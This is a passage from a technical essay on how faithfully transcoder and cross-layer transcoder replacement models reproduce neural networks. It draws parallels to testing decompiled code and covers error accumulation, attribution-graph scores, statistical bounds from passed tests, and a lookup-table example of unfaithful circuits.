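$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ puts the two errors on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL divergence. This training favours features that matter for the model's predictions, but it also makes comparisons by KL divergence less fair to transcoders trained on reconstruction error alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises this concern about its own results. Its method, which trains on the final predictions, had beaten transcoders trained layer by layer, so the researchers retrained the transcoders with the same KL objective and compared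 again.

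## Replacing every MLP layer at once

In a full replacement model, only the first substitute receives the same input as the MLP layer it replaces. Its output is slightly wrong, so the second substitute receives a slightly wrong residual stream and adds its own error to it. Researchers usually train transcoders on activations from the original model, so the later substitutes also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. A model with all 17 layers replaced can therefore score poorly even if each substitute scores well on its own.

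### How errors grow from layer to layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the original's residual stream after layer $\ell$, for all the tokens of a text at once, and $\hat h_\ell$ the replacement model's. Write $F$ for the original's next layer, including its attention, and $\hat F$ for the same layer with a transcoder in place of the MLP. The distance between the two models after layer $\ell$ is $\delta_\ell = \|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|$. To bound the distance one layer later, compare both models with a third vector, $\hat F(h_\ell)$, which the spliced layer would produce from the original's input:

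$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \|\hat F(\hat h_\ell) - F(h_\ell)\| \le \|\hat F(\hat h_\ell) - \hat F(h_\ell)\| + \|\hat F(h_\ell) - F(h_\ell)\| .$$

The last term is the transcoder's error on the original's own activations, which is what a single-layer test measures. Suppose it is never more than $\varepsilon$. The term before it is the effect of feeding the spliced layer an altered input. If the layer never stretches a difference between two inputs by more than a factor $K$, this term is at most $K\delta_\ell$, and

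$$\delta_{\ell+1} \le K\,\delta_\ell + \varepsilon .$$

Both models start from the same token vectors, so $\delta_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $L$ times gives

$$\delta_L \le \varepsilon\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{L-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1},$$

where the last form requires $K \neq 1$. For 17 layers with $K = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is $0.05 \times 40.5 \approx 2.0$, about 40 times the error of one layer. It depends heavily on $K$:

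| K | Bound after 17 layers, with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 1.1 | 2.03 |
| 1.2 | 5.30 |

If we measure distances as fractions of the residual stream's typical length, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is an error of 5%. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions are 2 apart, so a bound of 2.0 rules out almost nothing.

This worst case assumes that every layer makes its largest possible error and that all the errors point in the same direction. With $K = 1$ and errors in unrelated directions, the total would typically be about $0.05\sqrt{17} \approx 0.21$ instead of 0.85. The bound as written applies only to per-layer transcoders. In a CLT, a feature computed from an altered input can write to every later layer, so the inequality would need a term for each earlier layer.

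Exactly equivalent functions don't have this problem, because if $\varepsilon = 0$, every $\delta_\ell$ is zero, however large $K$ is. If someone decompiles a program of 1,000 functions, and each recompiled function returns the same results and makes the same changes to memory as the original, then every function receives the same inputs as before and the whole program behaves the same. A proof of equivalence or a byte match for each function would therefore be enough to show that the program is correct, provided the functions are linked correctly. Passing tests would not be enough, because a wrong result on an untested input could spread to other functions.

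### Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLP layers in their small 18-layer model. With their largest CLT (10 million features), the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They used prompts where the original predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens.

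The same CLT had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, the largest CLT had 30 million features, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235. The 50% match is for the small model only and may not hold for Haiku, because its CLT reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately.

A match of 50% is compatible with good individual layers. If each of the 17 substitutes, spliced in alone, preserved the top token 96% of the time, and their failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it only about half the time, since $0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$. This is only an illustration, because real failures are not independent and one layer's error can cancel another's. Ameisen and colleagues call the output match a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result.

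The match improved as the CLTs grew, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. That comparison favours CLTs because they have 153 decoders here, while per-layer transcoders have 17. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others.

### Whole-model tests outside language

Replacing every MLP layer can cause large errors even in a model with few layers. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Performance fell substantially when they let the errors run through both the attention and the MLP layers, so they copied the attention outputs from a run of the original model and replaced only the MLP outputs.

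With this help, the CLT recovered most of the original's performance. On recognizing protein families, its average F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.92 for the original and 0.50 for per-layer transcoders (a perfect classifier scores 1). Its predictions of how well mutated proteins function had a rank correlation of 0.41 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.50 for the original and 0.38 for per-layer transcoders. Because the original supplied the correct attention outputs in these tests, the scores are not evidence that the replacement model can run on its own.

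Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, let the errors accumulate in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class whose short text is closest to it. They trained their transcoders on the original model's activations, then replaced the MLP outputs in more and more of its 12 layers. The table gives the share of images each version classified correctly from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

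| Layers replaced | Per-layer transcoders (%) | CLT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 61.65 | 61.65 |
| Last two | 61.48 | 61.20 |
| Last five | 61.10 | 62.08 |
| Last nine | 56.16 | 54.84 |
| All twelve | 53.89 | 51.12 |

Replacing the last five layers did little harm, but replacing all twelve with the CLT caused a drop of more than ten points, even though the CLT's reconstruction was good on average, explaining about 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The drop could come from replacing more layers or from replacing earlier ones, whose errors pass through more of the network. The table doesn't separate these causes, because the versions with more replaced layers also include earlier ones.

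When the researchers replaced all twelve layers, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than CLTs on this image collection and two others. CLTs did better on Anthropic's language model and the protein model. So far, CLTs do not have a consistent advantage in whole-model tests.

Accuracy stayed near the original model's when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs for a single token per image, the class token, even in all twelve layers. CLIP uses this token's final vector as its summary of the image. The researchers suggest that the summary draws on many layers, which would make it less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A simpler possible explanation is that the tokens for the parts of the image kept their true MLP outputs, so the class token could still get nearly correct information from them through attention at every layer.

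Small differences in reconstruction can greatly affect accuracy once errors accumulate. For a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller parts, one CLT left 5.0% of the variance unexplained and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100, another image collection, from 84.34% to 83.12%. Another CLT left 9.2% unexplained and lowered accuracy to 70.78%. The unexplained variance less than doubled, but the loss of accuracy was 11 times as large. Average reconstruction also doesn't reliably predict accuracy. On CIFAR-100, two CLTs for this version each explained 93.7% of the variance, but full replacement gave 62.45% accuracy with one and 58.82% with the other.

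In an image generator, errors can also accumulate from one run of the model to the next. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 schnell, which starts from random noise and runs the same transformer four times to produce a picture, so an error in the first run changes the input to the second. The model's early blocks have separate MLP layers for the image and the text prompt. The researchers replaced both in 16 of these blocks, 32 MLP layers in all, and used no correction terms. The other 41 blocks ran unchanged.

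At the end of training, normalized errors were 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders and 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders. The researchers ran the original and replacement models on 512 prompts and compared their latents, the compressed images that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.784, and the mean squared error was 0.479. In ten example pairs, the replacement model kept the overall composition, object placement and style but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

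Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are accurate enough for studying the model's internal pathways. The examples support only the weaker claim that the replacement model usually generates a similar image. A useful baseline for judging the 0.784 similarity would be the similarity between two images that the original model generates from the same prompt with different noise.

### Adapters that replace only a difference

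A substitute has an easier task if the original MLP layers do most of the work. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning model's attention layers but put the base model's MLP layers back in. Beside each MLP they added a small transcoder, called an adapter, to supply what fine-tuning had changed:

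$$\mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(x) + T_\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{reasoning}}_\ell(x).$$

The model has 28 layers, and each adapter has 8,192 features. Each adapter was trained on the replacement model's own residual stream, so its training inputs included the errors of earlier adapters.

Hu and colleagues tested the adapters on five million tokens of text that the reasoning model had written. They also had each model answer questions from reasoning benchmarks, and they cut off any response that started repeating itself.

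| Model | Top-1 agreement with the reasoning model (%) | Responses cut off for repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base MLP layers, no adapters | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| With adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 86.4 | 12.0 |
| With adapters, L0 of about 10 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| Base MLP layers, fine-tuned to match | 91.5 | 1.2 |

The adapters came close to the fine-tuned MLP layers, which have no sparsity requirement. But even without adapters, the model agreed with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens, so 90.8% agreement is much weaker evidence about the adapters than it would be about transcoders that replace whole MLP layers. The rates also aren't comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because Hu and colleagues trained their adapters on the final predictions and did not select difficult tokens.

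The cut-off rates measure how errors accumulate, which top-1 agreement does not. In the agreement test, both models read the same fixed text, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. When the replacement model writes its own answer, each wrong token becomes part of its input. The reasoning model fell into repetition in only 0.2% of responses, yet the adapters usually recovered 50% to 90% of the benchmark accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

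Training on the final predictions could produce a misleading success, in which later adapters learn to cancel the errors of earlier ones. The whole would then score well although the separate parts were wrong. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues added a bridging loss, which switches from one model to the other partway through a forward pass:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; M_{>\ell}(\hat h_\ell)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\; \hat M_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

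Here $y$ is the reasoning model's output distribution, $M_{>\ell}$ is its layers after layer $\ell$, and $\hat M_{>\ell}$ is the replacement model's layers after layer $\ell$. Half of the sum rewards a residual stream that the reasoning model's later layers can use, and the other half rewards adapters that work when they receive the reasoning model's residual stream. Computing this at every layer would take a lot of compute, so each training step used one layer chosen at random. With 28 layers, there are $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) possible mixtures of original and replacement layers, and the loss covers only some of them.

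The researchers then tested partial replacements, taking only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$ or a single layer from the replacement model. KL divergence was always lower than with all the layers replaced. If later adapters had mainly been repairing earlier errors, replacing only the first few layers should have produced larger errors than replacing them all. Hu and colleagues conclude that internal errors do not accumulate beyond what appears in the final output. Errors still accumulate, though, as the divergence fell steadily when more of the reasoning model's own layers were kept.

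Without the bridging loss, the distance between the two models' residual streams stayed very low, but the partial replacements had higher KL divergence, especially those that replaced the last $k$ layers. A small distance between residual streams therefore does not ensure that one model's layers can work in place of the other's.

### Neurons with a trained correction

Ameisen and colleagues found that the model's own neurons were worse substitutes than transcoder features on both reconstruction and output match, even when sparsified by setting weak activations to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B, but only for neurons without any correction. Keeping only the most active neurons at each token gave high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output.

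They then trained a linear map for the result. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_i$ is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and $S$ is the set of neurons kept, the corrected output is

$$\hat y = W\sum_{i\in S} a_i w_i = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,(W w_i).$$

The correction does not change which neurons are active or their activations. It only gives each neuron a new output vector, as the right-hand side shows. With the map, the neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. The pattern also appeared in other models. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input and another term for each neuron improved FVU but not KL divergence.

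The researchers infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but they trained the neurons' linear map on both FVU and KL divergence, so it was directly optimized for KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. Training the same kind of map for the transcoders' outputs, with the same loss, would test whether the advantage comes from the neurons or from the training.

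Even so, ranking these replacement models by FVU would put the transcoders first, although the corrected neurons predict the original model's next-token probabilities more accurately.

### A replacement model that matches by construction

A full replacement model that gets the next token wrong is of limited use for explaining why the original got it right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. Mazur and colleagues build one in the same way for FLUX, with separate transcoders for each layer:

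1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalization steps, and the input $x_\ell$ and output $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$ of each MLP layer.
2. Give each transcoder the recorded input and calculate its error, $e_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) - \mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_\ell)$.
3. Run the model again with the recorded attention weights and scaling factors, and with $\mathrm{TC}_\ell(x) + e_\ell$ in place of each MLP layer.

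At the first layer, the transcoder's output plus the recorded error equals the true MLP output. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original run, and its recorded error is also exactly right. The same holds for every later layer, so the final predictions match the original model's for this prompt.

The match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. Suppose one entry of an MLP output is 5. If the transcoder returns 3, the error term is 2. A useless transcoder that returns 0 gets an error term of 5, and the sum is still 5. The same trick would work on decompiled code. The faulty version of `count_above`, which uses `>=` instead of `>`, might return 4 for a test input when the right answer is 3. A wrapper that subtracts 1 for that input would make the test pass without fixing the function.

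In practice, the match is exact only up to rounding. Mazur and colleagues used the local replacement model for one of FLUX's four runs at a time and left the other three unchanged. The mean squared error in the final latent was about 0.00008 when they replaced the last run and 0.025, over 300 times as large, when they replaced the first. They explain that later runs can amplify small rounding differences. Cosine similarity was still 0.985, far above the 0.784 of the full replacement model without error terms.

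Researchers accept these artificial corrections because they make the model easier to analyse. With the attention weights and scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and whose edges show how much each node contributes to another. The graph leaves out where the errors come from, so the error nodes have no incoming edges. It also leaves out why the attention weights have the values they do.

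### Scoring the graph instead of the output

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the computation depends on error nodes. Their completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Their stricter replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes.

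Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.80 regardless of path length. The replacement score falls as paths get longer. It is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for paths of two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ for paths of four.

For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| Substitute, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
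|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of substitute leave almost the same share of each node's input unexplained, but the CLT does much better over whole paths. Shorter paths are a likely reason. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT combined into features at the first layer. A higher score therefore depends partly on how the substitute arranges the computation, and the original model may go through the longer chain.

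A high replacement score doesn't make a graph readable either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph built from all of a model's neurons would score 1.0, because it would need no error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but transcoders trained with a TopK rule did not.

A full graph may have millions of edges, too many for people to read, so researchers remove the less important nodes. This lowers the score, because the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Mazur and colleagues report a similar measure for FLUX after removing nodes. Earlier features accounted for 46% of the input to image-side features and 84% of the input to text-side features. Errors accounted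 for 30% of the input to image-side features.

On some prompts, error nodes dominate. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt that mixed upper- and lower-case letters within words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the mixed-case words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. The local replacement model still reproduced the original model's output exactly.

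## How far a passing score reaches beyond the test

Every score so far comes from a limited set of inputs, such as ten test cases or a few million tokens of text. People who use decompiled code or a replacement model mostly care about inputs outside that set.

### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose a decompiled function gives a wrong result on a share $p$ of the inputs it will meet in use. A test that draws one of those inputs at random passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, applies this formula to a bug that appears in 10% of runs. Five runs will all succeed 59% of the time despite the bug, and it takes 44 runs to bring the chance that all succeed below 1%.

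To get an upper bound on $p$, we can look for the failure rate at which $n$ passes would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean run of $n$ tests would have been less than 5% likely.

| Tests passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
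| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 765 | 0.4% |

According to *ConAIR* (2024), the original Python problems average 3.1 tests each in MBPP and 7.8 in HumanEval. Even if the tests were drawn at random, a function that passed all the tests for a typical HumanEval problem could still be wrong on almost a third of its inputs.

The probability that a passing function is good also depends on how often the decompiler is right, so the 95% is not that probability. Suppose every wrong function fails on 30% of inputs and therefore passes ten random tests 2.8% of the time. If the decompiler gets 80 of 100 functions right, fewer than one of the 20 wrong ones will pass on average, and under 1% of the passing functions will be wrong. If it gets only five right, between two and three of the 95 wrong ones will pass on average, and about 35% of the passing functions will be wrong. The 4.9%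 that Liu and colleagues found by fuzzing is the share of passing functions that were wrong, and it reached 13% for one decompiler.

Retries weaken the evidence too. If a repair loop produces 15 different wrong versions, each with an independent 2.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. That chance can be higher if the model sees the expected outputs.

### Tests are seldom random draws

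The bound requires independent tests whose inputs occur as often as they would in real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. They explain that inputs that cause failures often lie close together, so similar tests tend to pass or fail together. Treating such tests as independent can make a program look more reliable than the evidence supports, though the resulting claim is sometimes still conservative enough.

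Most decompiled functions return the same result each time they run on the same input, so repeating a test helps only with intermittent bugs. For other bugs, new evidence has to come from new inputs.

The ten tests that come with `decode6` show how far a test set can be from a random sample. All their arguments lie between 0 and 124. The two wrong versions passed all ten tests. If the tests were random draws, that would put the versions' failure rates below 26%, but they failed on 30% and 34% of the generated inputs.

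A fuzzer chooses inputs that reach new parts of the code, so those two percentages don't measure failure rates in real use. One version returns the coordinates (8, −2) instead of (12, 6) for an index of 100, a width of 16 and a height of 8. The other overflows at a width of ten billion. The first error could easily turn up in practice, while the second may never matter to someone who works with small grids.

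Choosing tests well can matter more than adding tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval to about 764 tests per problem and found wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. A reduced set of about 16 tests per problem lowered language models' pass rates by almost as much. Choosing tests that had already caught models' wrong solutions was the most effective way to build the reduced set. Such a set finds familiar mistakes efficiently, but it isn't a random sample, so the bound does not apply to it.

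Covering every line or branch is not enough either, as the signed comparisons in `nested_if_deep` showed. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) gives an example of decompiled code that passes every supplied test, including boundary cases, but is not equivalent to the original. Its method compares the two programs symbolically, starting with code the tests have not reached. It also looks for new paths through code they have reached, since that code can behave differently on other inputs. When the comparison finds an input for which the predicted outputs differ, the method runs both binaries on that input.

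### What an average can hide

One wrong result is enough to fail a decompiled function, but a replacement model's average score has no natural pass mark.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A mean KL divergence of 0.01 nats could come from an error of 0.01 nats at every token, or from an error of 1 nat at 1% of tokens and none elsewhere. Suppose the original gives one token a probability of 90% and one other token the remaining 10%. An error of 0.01 nats lowers the 90% to about 85%, which hardly matters. An error of 1 nat lowers it to about 24%, so the replacement favours the other token.

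Because KL divergence is never negative, the mean limits how common large errors can be. The share of tested tokens with an error of at least $t$ is at most the mean divided by $t$. With a mean of 0.01 nats, at most 1% of the tokens can be off by 1 nat or more, and at most 0.1% by 10 nats or more. A text of 1,000 tokens could still contain one completely wrong prediction, and it could be the one a researcher wants to explain.

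In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the gap between average and worst case can be large for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that supposedly carries out one task. To test each circuit, they kept its own computations and replaced everything else with activations from another prompt. They ran a million pairs of prompts for each of three published circuits and measured the KL divergence from the full model.

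| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next parameter in a Python docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Naming the person who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

These errors are much larger than a good transcoder's, partly because a circuit leaves out most of the model. But they show that a mean can hide large errors on one kind of input. Many of the worst cases in the last task involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The test set had only eight possible objects. In a larger, more varied set, romantic objects would be rarer and affect the mean less.

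We can give a replacement model a pass mark by setting a limit for each token, such as 1 nat, and counting anything above it as a failure. By the earlier bound, if 300 independently chosen tokens all stay under the limit, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such tokens exceed it. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the same mathematics to show that 59 samples are enough for the largest observed error to be an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

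Tokens from the same text are not independent. The million pairs came from combining 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others, and the researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples. Gemma Scope's evaluation used about two million tokens from 2,048 sequences, so its effective sample size is probably well below two million.

Research on compressed language models suggests that KL divergence measured on one kind of text is also a poor predictor of how often a model's top token changes on another. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A better compression method cut the divergence to 29–57% of its previous value, but cut the share of changed tokens only to 55–77%. When the researchers used measurements on one collection of text to predict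 changes on another, KL divergence gave median errors of 34% to 53%. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, gave median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%. Nobody has shown that transcoders follow the same pattern, but total variation would be easy to report alongside KL divergence.

### How the choice of prompts moves the score

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% agreement for their small model on tokens that it predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Mao, Zhao and colleagues reported 98.7% agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (May 2026). They studied software that lets a chatbot remember facts about its user. The model extracts facts from a conversation, decides whether each one should change what it has stored, and later answers questions from memory.

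| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | A CLT with 10 million features | Per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each |
| Text | Short passages from a general training collection | Prompts for the three memory tasks |
| Token scored | One the model gets right with under 80% confidence | The first token after a fixed opening such as `{"answer":"` |
| Error terms | None | Not specified |
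| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 98.7% |

The two tests differed in difficulty, so these figures don't show that the Qwen transcoders are nearly twice as good. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately removed the easy tokens. Mao and colleagues tested one position in each prompt, and in their second task the model is prompted to answer with one of only four words: add, update, delete or none. If the model strongly favors one of the four, the transcoders can introduce a fair amount of error without changing its choice.

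Suppose a replacement model agrees with the original on 99% of easy tokens and 50% of hard ones. Its score will be 50% on a test with only hard tokens, 99% on one with only easy tokens, and 84% on text where 70% of the tokens are easy.

The 98.7% agreement also comes from only 150 prompts, 50 for each of three tasks, of which 148 matched. Even if the prompts were independent draws, the true rate of disagreement on such prompts could be about 4%. For the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3, agreement was 97.3%, or two fewer matches.

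The missing detail about error terms matters more. Mao and colleagues build their feature graphs from a local replacement model, which includes error terms. If they also used it for the agreement test, a score near 100% was guaranteed, so it doesn't measure the quality of the transcoders. They cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no sign of the features behind fact extraction in the smallest model. That argument works only if the test left out the error terms. A fair comparison of the two sets of transcoders would need at least the same rule for choosing tokens and no error terms in either model.

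### What the output is compared with

A score also depends on the reference, meaning whatever the researcher treats as the right answer.

| Reference | Source of the expected result | If the original makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The source's unit tests | Answers the programmer wrote down | The tests normally miss it |
| The original binary's behaviour | A run of the original on the same input | The decompiled code must repeat it |
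| The true next token | The text itself | The replacement can gain by correcting it |
| The original model's distribution | A run of the original on the same text | The replacement must repeat it |

Unit tests and next-token prediction both judge a reconstruction by a standard that doesn't come from the original program or network. They measure how well the reconstruction does the job, which is slightly different from how faithfully it copies the original. If a programmer mistakenly wrote `>=` where the function needed `>`, a language model might restore the intended `>` while decompiling it. This would improve the code but make the decompilation less accurate, and an analyst looking for the bug would not find it. The unit tests would not detect the change, because the original has to pass them too, so they contain only inputs on which it behaves as intended.

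Anthropic's choice of tokens has a similar effect. The original model predicted every token in the test correctly, so agreeing with it was the same as predicting the true next token. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show whether the replacement model repeats the original's mistakes.

Using the original's behaviour as the reference avoids this problem and makes it easy to add inputs, because nobody has to write down the expected outputs. But the original must behave consistently, and a program that reads uninitialized memory may give different results on two runs of the same input. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a difference in their GitHub functions and known vulnerabilities only if it appeared again in four further runs of both versions. Abusabha and Hwang note that some studies compare decompiled code with variants of the original program that should behave the same, instead of with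 the original.

### Inputs unlike the test set

A larger sample tightens the bound only for the kind of input it contains. The graph for the malware request in mixed upper- and lower-case letters consisted almost entirely of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say this poor reconstruction is unsurprising, because they trained their CLT mostly on text unlike that request. They also warn that even a CLT with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original, and so make large errors on unusual inputs.

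An ordinary evaluation would probably miss such a case. Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs on 260 random prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were of some unusual kind, a random set of 260 would have a 77% chance of containing none. In a larger set, a few bad results would hardly change the average. But someone trying to get past a model's safety training picks unusual prompts on purpose, so their rarity in ordinary text doesn't make them safe to ignore.

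Security analysts who use decompiled code have the same difficulty, since attackers also look for inputs that the programmer did not expect. Liu and colleagues' fuzzed inputs reached 96% of the branches in an average HumanEval function but only 74% in an average function with a known vulnerability. When the decompiled version of a vulnerable function matches the original on every test input, about a quarter of the branches may never have run.

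The failure on the malware prompt was visible because researchers can run the original model on any prompt they want to explain, measure the transcoders' errors there, and see when the graph is unreliable. When a decompiled function returns a wrong number on an untested input, nobody gets such a warning unless someone also runs the original binary on that input.

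## Same outputs by a different mechanism

A reconstruction can produce the same output as the original on every input but compute it differently. This often doesn't matter for decompiled code. *SCRIBE* (2026), for example, presents a way to fix security flaws in programs that exist only as binaries, by applying a source-level patch to the decompiled code and recompiling it. The patched program has to work, but it can use a different method from the original programmer's.

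A replacement model is meant to explain the original, so if it produces the same outputs by a different mechanism, the explanation is wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare replacement models to model organisms in biology. In both cases, researchers study a convenient substitute and assume that it resembles the real thing closely enough. Šekrst and Geld argue that matching outputs cannot justify that assumption.

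### A lookup table that passes every test

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an example small enough to test on every possible input. The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew its mechanism. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. It takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the output is true for four of the 16 possible input combinations.

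The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The value $e$ is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $f$ is 1 in the reverse case, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Since $e$ and $f$ are never both 1, and neither are $g$ and $h$, the sum reaches 2 only if both pairs differ. Here is the calculation for $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$:

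| Value | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $f$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| $g$ | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| $h$ | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| $i$ | 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it became a lookup table that used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the true inputs and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated on inputs for which one of the XORs is false, and cancelled the values that should be zero.

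A simplified table needs only four features to produce the final answer:

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\imath = {}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3).\end{aligned}$$

Each term is 1 for exactly one of the true inputs and 0 for the other 15.

The difference shows up if we run the network on the input in the table but set $h$ to zero after the first layer. The original's second layer then computes 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the answer changes from true to false. In the CLT, a first-layer feature has already written the answer, and no active second-layer feature reads $h$, so the answer stays true. The CLT passes all 16 tests, which cover every valid input, but someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network recognizes whole inputs in one step instead of combining two intermediate results.

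Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network learned the right mechanism. The second layer's transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it activated only when the answer was true. The structure of a per-layer transcoder doesn't guarantee this, because the residual stream still carries $a$ to $d$ at the second layer, so a transcoder there could have learned its own lookup table from them.

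### Why sparsity favours shortcuts

A CLT's training loss rewards accurate outputs and few active features, and neither term requires the CLT to keep the original model's intermediate steps. The researchers argue that the sparsity penalty favours skipping those steps, because activating another feature adds to the penalty, while having an already active feature write to more layers adds little.

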